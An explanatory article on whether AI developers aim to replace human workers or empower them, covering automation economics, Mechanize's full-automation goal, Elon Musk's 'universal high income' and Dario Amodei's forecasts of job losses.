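# What AI Is For: Developers' Statements on Replacing Human Labour or Empowering Workers

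## What it means to build AI to replace workers or to empower them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have said in essays, charters and policy papers what they think it is for, and much of what they say concerns paid work. Some of their founders want machines to do every job people now do for money. Some expect that outcome more than they want it, and write about how to limit the harm. Others say AI should make people more capable. Economists, trade unions, social democrats and the Catholic Church have proposed their own aims.

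The disagreement over whether AI should replace workers or empower them is older than the companies now building it. In 1960 the MIT computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly", in a partnership that could think in ways no brain had managed alone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence, which it is trying to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), quotes both passages and sides with Licklider.

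Automation means having a machine do a task that someone used to do for pay. Augmentation means using a machine to make a person better at work the person still does. New tasks are kinds of paid work that need human skill and did not exist before a technology. Displacement is the loss of a job, or some of its tasks, to a machine, whether or not the worker finds other work. These definitions are easier to apply with a specific workplace in mind.

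### An office of ten clerks

Ten clerks in an office each prepare 10 tax returns a day, for a total of 100. The owner then buys an AI tool that reads the customer's documents and fills in most of the form, and each clerk now finishes 20 a day. The number of clerks the office needs now depends on how many returns customers want.

| Returns customers want per day | Returns per clerk per day | Clerks needed |
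|---|---|---|
| 100, before the tool | 10 | 10 |
| 100, with the tool | 20 | 5 |
| 150, with the tool | 20 | 7.5 |
| 200, with the tool | 20 | 10 |
| 300, with the tool | 20 | 15 |

If demand stays fixed, the office cuts five jobs. If it lowers its fee and demand doubles, because people who used to struggle through the form at home now pay for help, it cuts none. If demand triples, the owner has to hire.

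In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen gives a formula for how technology affects employment in an industry. Employment equals the quantity customers want divided by output per worker, and each 1 per cent rise in output per worker changes employment by (ε − 1) per cent. Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1 per cent. Better technology therefore adds jobs in the industry if ε is above one and removes them if it is below one. The formula assumes that competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers. A firm with no competitors could leave its price unchanged, keep the savings and lay off workers.

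Automation can increase employment in an industry and later reduce it. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed roughly three times as much labour. An early nineteenth-century adult typically owned one set of clothes, according to Bessen's VoxEU article *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, and many people wanted more once cloth became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had plenty of clothes, so they no longer bought much more as prices kept falling. Bessen counts over 300,000 American production workers in broadwoven textiles in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign trade explains part of that drop. Demand for tax returns would probably level off sooner, since most people file one a year.

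Suppose demand for returns does stay at 100, and five clerks have nothing to do. With the tool, the office can search a customer's old returns for missed refunds, which used to take too long to be worth selling. Someone still has to interview the customer and argue the case with the tax authority. If this service occupies five people, the office has ten employees again, and half of them do work that nobody there did before. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish such "new work" from "more work", meaning a larger quantity of what people already do. New work requires expertise that few people have yet, and that scarcity tends to raise pay.

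Economies absorbed earlier machines in large part by creating new kinds of work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The share is smaller when measured from a later date. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* puts 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 in jobs introduced since 1970. New work also does not automatically keep pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades partly to faster displacement and partly to slower creation of new tasks.

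New work may also come too late, or go to somebody else. Esposito and Zhang report that American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, while employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million over the same twenty years. Many of the people at the newer firms did familiar jobs, so the figure measures employment at new employers, not new tasks, but it suggests that a redundant tax clerk's next job might be at a firm that doesn't exist yet. The speed of AI's improvement also matters. In the same economists' model, a sudden jump in AI efficiency cuts hired hours by 4.6 per cent at once, whereas the same jump spread over seven years produces a dip of only a quarter of a per cent.

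### Which tasks, and how many

Job counts don't show what happens to pay. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two groups of clerks whose work seemed equally likely to be computerised forty years ago. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their numbers grew by 175 per cent.

The explanation is that the machines did different tasks in each job. Accounting software handled filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Scanners and stock systems handled the tracking and pricing that had once required training, and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson found that a rise of one standard deviation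 in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18 per cent rise in its wages. In the tax office, a tool that only fills in forms and one that answers hard questions of tax law could save the same number of hours but have opposite effects on a clerk's pay.

The form-filling tool automates a task, augments each clerk who stays, and may displace five others, so the owner can truthfully call it automation or augmentation, depending on the audience. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction "conceptually vague, empirically undertested", and the office example supports the charge of vagueness. The words still mark a real difference at the extremes, between a tool that is useless without a skilled person and a system that needs no person.

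Bessen's reassuring result does not apply at the second extreme. The formula covers technology that raises output per worker and explicitly excludes machines that replace the worker completely, which Bessen considered rare in 2019. If a system prepares tax returns with no clerk involved, the office needs no clerks for them, whether customers want 100 returns or 100,000. If it can also interview customers and argue with the tax authority, the refund service creates no jobs either. Economists use "full automation" for the general condition in which machines do all or nearly all the work that people now do for pay.

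The principle of comparative advantage supports human work even if machines are better at every task. It holds that a party worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. Suppose a machine can prepare 1,000 tax returns or settle 40 disputes a day, while a clerk can prepare 10 returns or settle 4 disputes. In the time it takes to settle one dispute, the machine could prepare 25 returns, but the clerk could prepare only 2.5. As long as machine time is scarce, the owner does better to give the clerk the disputes.

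The principle does not determine the wage. The clerk saves a tenth of a machine-day by handling four disputes, so the owner will pay at most what that tenth is worth. That is $200 if a machine-day costs $2,000, but only $10 if the cost drops to $100. At $10, the clerk would still have a job but could not pay the rent.

### Where the money goes

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital. Suppose the tax office takes in $1 million a year and pays ten clerks $60,000 each. Setting other costs aside, labour's share is 60 per cent. If the office takes in the same amount but employs only five clerks at the same pay, labour's share falls to 30 per cent, and the other 70 per cent goes to the owner and the supplier of the tool.

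The labour share in American nonfarm business was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent, while hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation. The labour share fell again in the third quarter, with the index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) dropping from 94.4 to 93.7 (2017 = 100). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a different measure, employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6 per cent in that quarter.

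Labour's share of American national income had already fallen from 58 to 52 per cent between 1981 and 2016, years before ChatGPT, Acemoglu and colleagues note, so these figures should not be read as the effect of AI. The share had risen through the first eight decades of the twentieth century, even though factories and offices were continually automating. They say new tasks provided most of the offset to automation.

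Governments can change the split before or after markets set incomes. Redistribution changes incomes afterwards, through taxes and transfers. For example, the state taxes the owner's extra profit and sends money to the five former clerks. Predistribution uses rules on ownership, bargaining and technology to change what markets pay in the first place. The clerks might own part of the business, or have a union contract that lets them negotiate over the tool before the owner installs it.

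Political traditions differ in which of these they favour. Liberals, in the broad European sense, have mostly wanted technology to widen what individuals can do and free them from drudgery. They have relied on competition to spread the gains and on a safety net for people who lose out. John Maynard Keynes, a liberal, warned of technological unemployment in a 1930 essay that also looked forward to a fifteen-hour working week. Social democrats have generally welcomed productive machinery too, provided workers get a say in how it is introduced and a share of the gains. Swedish unions after the Second World War accepted the closure of inefficient plants as part of a bargain that included retraining and full employment.

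### Forecasts, goals, promises and proposals

People arguing about what AI companies "want" often mix up different kinds of statement. If the owner of the tax office tells the staff, "Half of these jobs will be gone in two years," that is a forecast. "I want to run this office without clerks" is a goal. "None of you will be worse off" is a promise. "The government should pay a year's wages to anyone a machine replaces" is a policy proposal. An owner could make any one of these statements and reject the other three.

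Forecasts, goals, promises and proposals also call for different checks. Later data will show whether a forecast was right, though the person who made it may have feared that outcome. A goal can be compared with the speaker's products and spending. A promise should be judged by whether the speaker has the means to keep it. No AI company sets taxes or decides what other employers pay, so a company that promises that nobody will lose out is making a promise on behalf of governments. A proposal commits its author to very little until someone with authority takes it up, so the author's lobbying records and spending are more informative than the text.

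The categories overlap. A developer who forecasts mass job losses is also selling the product that would cause them, so the forecast is not fully detached. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence is harder to classify. Read strictly, it sets a target for what machines can do and leaves open whether anyone should lose a job. As the example of the disputes showed, a machine's owner may have reason to leave a task to a person even when the machine does it better. But a company that meets the target will have given every employer the means to replace staff, so readers have some reason to treat the definition as a goal about employment.

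### Four questions for every case

Since a single tool can count as automation or augmentation, those labels are a poor way of sorting developers' positions. It is more useful to ask of each one:

- What is AI for?
- Who directs it?
- How do people get their income?
- Who holds power afterwards?

The same software might have served the tax office whether it wanted to cut its payroll or start the refund service. Companies tend to choose payroll cuts. Simon Johnson, who teaches at MIT Sloan, told the business school that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" because it takes so little managerial imagination. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues more broadly in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that technologists, executives and policy-makers all have excessive incentives to automate, even though augmentation would create more value.

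In Johnson's account, the outcome depends on what leaders, meaning managers, want to do with AI. Workers and voters might want some of that authority. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* objects that talk of a "Turing trap" obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is what Jeff Bezos did to bookselling, and the paper asks in reply whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. The question is fair, because a product can augment its users while the people who work behind it have no say.

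Most adults now depend for their income on selling their labour or on someone who does. In Autor and Thompson's view, one of the labour market's main benefits to a democracy is that it spreads income widely, because most people have skills worth paying for. If machines made those skills worthless, people would have to get their income from ownership or from the state, and theories of justice differ on what they could then claim as a right.

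Government payments could replace workers' lost income, but not their economic leverage, which is the power people have because others need their work. A former clerk living on a monthly payment may be just as well off as when she worked, but she no longer has the leverage of being able to strike. Brynjolfsson argues that workers whom machines can replace lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Autor and Thompson list democratic stability, income distribution and social organisation as the three great challenges that would follow an end to labour scarcity.

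People who lose their economic leverage may still have political power through their votes. Pensioners have almost no economic leverage, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid of them because they vote. But pensioners live among people who work and whose taxes pay for the pensions. Nobody has yet seen how much a vote protects people in a country where employers need hardly anyone.

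## Full automation as the declared goal: Mechanize and Elon Musk

Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, wants machines to do all the work that people now do for pay. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in 2025. In their one-page launch statement, *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they said they would build what "will enable the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu also promised "the full automation of all work" in a post on X, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*. The founders are explicit about this goal, whereas it is unclear whether OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence amounts to a goal about employment.

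### Practice workplaces for AI

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI models that other companies make. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simulated tax office might contain a fake inbox, a folder of customers' documents and the form-filling software. An AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, would prepare a return, a grading program would mark it, and the cycle would repeat many thousands of times. The founders also want to simulate the messier parts of a job, such as coordinating with others, coping with interruptions and finishing long tasks that have no clear criteria for success.

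So far the company has concentrated on software engineering. Its agents add features, deploy applications and debug unfamiliar code, and the system marks their work automatically, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). In May 2026 Mechanize released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that runs Nintendo Game Boy Advance games. Code suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether it works. Scoring how well a clerk calmed a customer who owes back taxes is much harder, so success at programming is weak evidence that the method will extend to every job.

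The founders call the potential market "absurdly large", estimating it as everything that workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Employers would save that much if machines did all the work for free, so the figure is closer to a ceiling on savings than a sales forecast. If competing suppliers offered an AI tax clerk for a tenth of a clerk's salary, they would collect only a tenth of the wage bill. The total also includes the pay of roofers and nurses, most of whose work a simulated office would not cover, and it values labour at today's wages, which the founders expect full automation to destroy.

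### The reaction at the launch

Some of the angriest critics had admired the founders' earlier work. All three founders had been at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In *You Better Mechanize*, thezvi describes it as an AI safety organisation. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Other X users questioned Epoch's integrity. In a post that Tech Edition (2025) quoted, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, expressed "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but expected "a huge loss for most humans".

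Besiroglu responded by repeating that Mechanize would lift the economy, according to eWeek. That does not answer Elmore or Aguirre, since a bigger economy could still be dangerous or leave most people with nothing. The founders made a fuller case in two essays that October, one about income and one about whether anyone can choose a different course. Neither essay discusses the risk that AI systems might escape human control, which is PauseAI's main concern.

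### How people would live without wages

Barnett had worked through the economics three months before the launch. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula in which a country's output (Y) depends on its technology (A), labour (L), capital such as factories and roads (K), and land (W):

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × Y / L. An AI system that can do any job counts as extra labour. The table shows what happens if nine AI workers arrive for every human one, with a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. These numbers are only for illustration.

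| | Output | Wage | Human wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI workers | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| Ten times the labour | 398 | 40 | 6% |
| Ten times the labour and capital | 794 | 79 | 6% |
| The same, with technology twice as good | 1,589 | 159 | 6% |

In the third row, output is almost eight times as large, but the wage has fallen by a fifth, so anyone who lives on wages alone is poorer. The owners of machines, other capital and land together receive nearly nineteen times as much as before. In the last row, better technology raises the wage above its starting level, and Barnett thinks this could continue for many years after such AI arrives.

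Barnett does not expect it to last. He argues that technology will eventually reach physical limits and land will remain scarce, so wages will sink as AI workers multiply. In past farming economies, when wages fell too low to live on, workers starved, and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AI workers need only energy, which may cost less than a person's food, so human wages could fall below subsistence. Comparative advantage would not prevent this, because it does not determine how much people are paid. Barnett guessed there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within twenty years, and 2 in 3 within a hundred.

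In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write that economic theory suggests full automation will make wages collapse, but that most people will probably be far better off because they will live on investments, rent and government transfers. They compare humanity's future to the position of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6 per cent of the country's workforce. Migrants do most of the work, and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. After full automation, AI systems would take the migrants' place. The founders calculate that if American GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

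The arithmetic works, given its assumptions. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost about $40 trillion a year. That is more than the country now produces, but only about 13 per cent of what an economy ten times as large would produce. The tax revenue is more doubtful. Payroll taxes and the personal income tax bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that is tax on pay. If wages collapse, the government will have to tax the owners of capital instead. The founders predict that governments will share out the wealth, but they don't propose such a tax.

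The founders' main evidence is that governments already redistribute on a large scale. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 per cent of GDP to between 15 and 35 per cent over about a century, and the rich have not managed to stop it. But over that century employers and armies needed ordinary people, who would lose that economic leverage under full automation. The founders also point to child labour, which declined as machines made families richer, but those children could stop working because their parents were still earning. Their example of Qatar is also a weak comparison, because its wealth comes largely from natural gas that the state owns, so the closest parallel would be a country whose government already owned the AI.

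As for private ownership, the founders note that most families have some retirement savings or property, and argue that in a much richer world even a little capital will pay for a comfortable retirement. A household with $20,000 in a retirement account would get $10,000 a year if the account grew tenfold along with the economy and then yielded 5 per cent. It might get more if capital's share of income also rose, but it would also have to own the right assets. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the gains from AI startups go increasingly to private investors. The paper's example is Elon Musk's company xAI, in which the sultan of Oman could buy a stake but an American with a workplace retirement account could not do so directly. Mechanize also had private investors, and its early backers included Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman,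 a former head of GitHub.

Trammell expects a global, steeply progressive tax on capital to be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality if AI lets the rich pass on their fortunes undisturbed and they do not become unusually generous. The founders admit that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider the risk small, "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", where a minority of the world's people live. Trammell adds that poorer countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machinery and know-how that make their underused workers more productive.

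### Whether anyone can choose

In October, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) rejected the idea that developers can choose between tools that help workers and agents that replace them. It argues that, at least to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", and that inventions appear soon after they become possible, often in two places at once. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Civilisations that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, currency and bureaucrats.

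The founders then consider technologies that societies appear to have refused, such as nuclear power. They argue that America could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but that many countries built nuclear weapons because those had no substitute. In their view, full automation has no substitute either. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They expect firms and countries that insist on keeping human workers to fall behind.

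The historical part of this argument is weak. The case of Hall and Héroult shows that neither man was indispensable, but both lived in societies that wanted cheap aluminium, so it doesn't show that every society must want the same things. The founders list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at independently, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never used them for transport, as Drago objects in *Technocalvinism*. (Drago co-founded another AI startup, Workshop Labs.) Eighty years after the first nuclear weapon, only nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. Kulveit complains that the argument also leaves out the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting together.

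Drago's more serious objection is that no evidence could count against the theory. If a society forgoes a technology, the theory's defenders can always say that the technology offered no decisive advantage, or that not enough time has passed. The founders do something like this with human cloning. They concede that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but say that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

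The point about the cleaning robots still holds. If a machine does the whole job for less than a person with a tool, competition will push employers towards the machine. Many economists who think governments can steer technology would accept this and try to change the relative costs. But the founders' argument is about where the economy ends up, and they accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if governments cannot forgo it. How fast full automation arrives matters a great deal for the founders' own theory of income, because a country needs time to replace taxes on wages.

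They want to hurry because faster invention could bring medical cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive, and a well-designed tax system would not help those who die before the cures arrive. This is a good reason for speed, but it has to be weighed against the chance that wages collapse before workers have another source of income. Both essays give the possible benefits much more space than that risk, and both end by advertising jobs for software engineers. Drago suspects that the talk of inevitability helps with recruitment, since people who think the outcome is fixed need not feel responsible for it.

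### The Google deal and a forecast of 2040

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. In August, Google was discussing paying around $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology and the right to hire some of its experts, according to Business Insider's sources, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) puts the company's staff at about 35, so the proposed payment came to more than $40 million per employee. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google had completed the deal by September and that Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August.

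Google apparently had a narrower goal than Mechanize's founders. Its coding agents were reputed to lag behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Mechanize could help train better ones. The purchase is therefore poor evidence that Google wants to automate every job. It does show that a company can build a product to automate every job and sell it to a buyer with a much more ordinary goal.

Erdil also works at Google DeepMind now. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an early investor in Mechanize, hosted a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which means Erdil thinks it about equally likely to come before or after that year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all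 intellectual work, as early as 2027.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems that improve AI research could set off a runaway acceleration without much more computing power or data. Erdil gives that a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent. Erdil's forecast has changed a lot. In an April 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel asked why automating remote work alone would take another thirty years.

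According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs "a plan that actually makes sense" for what is coming. That fits awkwardly with an essay from a year earlier, in which Erdil and the other founders compared humanity to a stream running down to a valley floor. Perhaps people can plan for something they can't prevent. But a plan for 2040 would have to settle who owns the machines, which the founders had mostly left to the generosity of future governments.

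### Musk's universal high income

Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, predicts a similar future but makes it sound easier. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI and robotics will make work optional within 20 years, and perhaps in as few as 10 or 15. He also expects everyone to have a "universal high income", which would end poverty and the need to save. The phrase is a variation on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, usually set at about what a person needs to get by.

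In a post on X in April 2026, Musk recommended "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). The government would first have to find the money. Paying each adult $50,000 a year, a fairly modest reading of "high", would cost $13.5 trillion annually, more than twice what the federal government now collects in all taxes.

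Musk recommended federal cheques without specifying how the government should fund them. It could tax the profits of AI and robotics companies, including Musk's own, or it could own part of those companies and pay out the dividends. It could also create new money, which would cause little inflation as long as machines kept producing enough extra goods to buy. Machines would not produce more land, though, so rents might absorb a good part of the cheque. The three funding methods would have very different effects on people who own shares in companies like Musk's.

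Musk's advice that there is no need to save also contradicts Mechanize's founders. They say people who already own some capital will be comfortable whatever the government does, while people who own nothing will depend on its help. Someone who stopped saving on Musk's advice would move from the first group to the second.

At a White House event on AI in late September 2026, Musk again called an age of abundance with universal high income the most likely outcome. But *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also said jobs would evolve rather than disappear, and *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that he said AI would increase the demand for human labour. If employers want more workers, most people can live on their wages and few will need a universal income. Both predictions could come true in sequence, with plenty of work for some years and optional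 work later, which is roughly the order Barnett expects for wages. In that case, Congress would have perhaps a decade to set up a source of revenue that does not depend on employment.

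## Anthropic: from "Machines of Loving Grace" to a warning about jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Mechanize's founders that AI will eventually be able to do all the work people now do for pay. But he does not call that a goal, and since 2025 he has repeatedly warned about possible job losses along the way, to which Anthropic's own Claude models would contribute.

Amodei has set out most of his thinking on the subject in two long essays. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, describes what could go right with AI. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, covers the risks and gives much more space to jobs.

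### The hopes of 2024

Both essays are about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, uses a computer as a remote employee would, and works on its own for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summarises this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

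Amodei named five areas of hope. His boldest prediction was that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and health into 5 to 10 and defeat most diseases. He expected much the same for mental illness. He was hopeful but less sure about poverty. He wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched countries like the United States, which produces about $75,000 per person, but did little for sub-Saharan Africa, which produces about $2,000. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace and democracy. He gave the fifth area, work and meaning, only a few paragraphs because he had no clear answers.

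Amodei's medical hopes already depend on automation. He stressed that he meant a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through lab robots and invents new methods, not just a tool for analysing biologists' data. A machine that can do a biologist's whole job could presumably prepare tax returns too, so the cures and the job losses would come from the same technology. Some medical progress needs only narrow tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but Amodei's timetable assumes general AI.

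He treats the meaning people get from work separately from the income. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and he points out that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He says he might spend a day trying to bike up a mountain faster without caring that someone else is far better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still devote years to a difficult project even if an AI could do it better and nobody paid them.

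That is plausible, but his examples are what a man with a demanding job does in his spare time. A clerk who loses her job has time for cycling, but she no longer sees her colleagues every day, and colleagues are a large part of many adults' social lives. By 2026 Amodei put more weight on the difficulty, writing that society would have to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, and might handle the change badly.

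### When AI does nine-tenths of a job

Amodei found the question of income harder, but he was optimistic about the short term. He argued that as long as AI is better at only 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent, get far more done and earn more, and that this 10 per cent will expand until it employs almost everyone.

Suppose that in the tax office, AI does its part of each return instantly and for free, while the clerk's part takes as long as it always did.

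| Share of each return that AI does | Returns per clerk per day | Returns per day that keep ten clerks busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 20 | 200 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No clerk needed | No number is enough |

At 90 per cent, output per clerk rises tenfold, so the office keeps all ten clerks only if demand also rises tenfold. Over a working year of 250 days, it would need 250,000 returns instead of 25,000. One office might manage that by taking customers from its competitors, but the whole industry could not.

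Lower prices would bring in some of the extra customers. If the office cuts its fee by 90% and demand has a constant price elasticity of ε, employment changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1). The office keeps all ten clerks if ε is 1, but needs only three if ε is 0.5 and 32 if ε is 1.5. But elasticity rarely stays constant over such a large fall in price, as the history of cotton cloth shows.

Higher pay is not certain either. Amodei assumes that the remaining tenth of the job makes a worker more valuable. As with the accounting and inventory clerks, that depends on whether the tenth requires expertise, like arguing with the tax authority, or is something almost anyone can do, like scanning documents.

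The table also shows that the benefit could end abruptly. As AI's share of the work rises from 90 to 99 per cent, each clerk becomes ten times as productive again, but at 100 per cent the office needs no clerks. In 2024 Amodei thought people would keep some paid work even then, as long as AI remained expensive at some tasks or machines lagged behind people in the physical world. He expected the human economy to keep making sense "even a little past the point" where powerful AI arrived.

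### What might replace wages

In the long run, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that this would stop being true. He wrote that the present economic system "will no longer make sense" and that society would need to discuss how to organise the economy. He pointed out that civilisation had moved from hunting to farming, then to feudalism, then to industry. Those changes took centuries or millennia, and at every stage somebody still needed most people's labour.

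Amodei suggested several possible replacements without endorsing any. One was a large universal basic income, which he suspected would be only a small part of the answer. Another was a capitalist economy run by AI systems, which would give people resources for whatever the systems judged, based on human values, to be worth rewarding. He also mentioned Whuffie, the reputation points that replace money in a Cory Doctorow novel. Finally, he raised the possibility that people might still have economic value in some way that standard economic models do not predict.

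The AI-run economy is the oddest of these, and it is in tension with an earlier passage in the same essay, where Amodei doubts that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of planning an economy without market prices, and says governments should not hand their economic policy to one. Many competing AI systems might avoid this problem by trading with each other at market prices. But people's income would still depend on an AI's assessment of what they deserved, and they could not threaten to stop work if they disliked the assessment.

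Amodei wrote that all these solutions had "tons of possible problems" and would need a lot of experimentation, and that exploitative or dystopian versions were possible. Like Mechanize's founders, he predicted the end of the wage economy without a detailed plan for what should follow, though he admitted, as they did not, that he didn't know how people would live.

### The forecast for entry-level office jobs

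Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Economic disruption is the fourth of the essay's five kinds of risk, after uncontrolled AI systems, terrorism and dictatorship. Amodei called the section on it "Player piano", after Kurt Vonnegut's novel about a society in which machines have left most people without useful work.

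In the part on jobs, Amodei defends his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) reports that he also expected unemployment to rise to between 10 and 20 per cent. Some readers took him to mean that AI was already displacing workers. He replied in January that it probably was not. He thought that AI good enough to do most or all jobs might exist in only a year or two, but that businesses would take longer to adopt it.

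The forecast will be hard to judge because Amodei writes in one passage that AI will "displace" jobs and in another that jobs will be "disrupted". Suppose four of the ten clerks are juniors and AI takes over half of their tasks. The owner might dismiss two of them, or keep all four and give them other work. Only the first outcome would be the mass job loss that newspapers reported, but "disrupted" describes both. The starting date is also unclear, so the five years could end in 2030, counting from the original warning, or in 2031, counting from the essay.

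### Why AI might not be like the tractor

Amodei starts with farming, the best historical evidence against the forecast. About 250 years ago, 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms. Better ploughs made each farmer more productive, and threshing machines then took over whole steps of the work, leaving farmers to do more of the rest. When combine harvesters did nearly everything, people moved to factories and later to offices. Only a few per cent of Americans now farm. Amodei says AI might follow the same course, but he "would bet pretty strongly against it" for four reasons.

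AI is improving much faster than farm machinery did. In two years, he writes, AI models went from struggling to write a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some of Anthropic's engineers. People need time to retrain and move, so fast change hurts them more. But he concedes that speed alone does not prevent an eventual recovery.

AI also covers a much broader range of abilities than earlier machines. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general skills, so a graduate who lost out to machines in one field could usually try the other two, but AI could affect all three at once. New tasks could make up for earlier automation because the old machines couldn't perform them. AI could do many of those new jobs as well, which makes its breadth the most serious of the four reasons.

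His third reason is that AI is moving up through the range of human ability, starting from the bottom. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at programming, and Amodei sees the same progression starting in other office work. Workers can learn new skills but cannot easily become more intelligent, and he fears that those with less intellectual ability could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

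This reason does not fit the forecast very well, because entry-level workers lack experience, not necessarily ability. A law graduate in her first week may be cleverer than the partner who hired her. Amodei had also suggested in 2024 that AI might narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers. It could do that and still threaten weaker workers' jobs. If a model writes as well as an average clerk, a weak clerk who uses it catches up with her colleagues, but her employer might then question whether the office still needs her.

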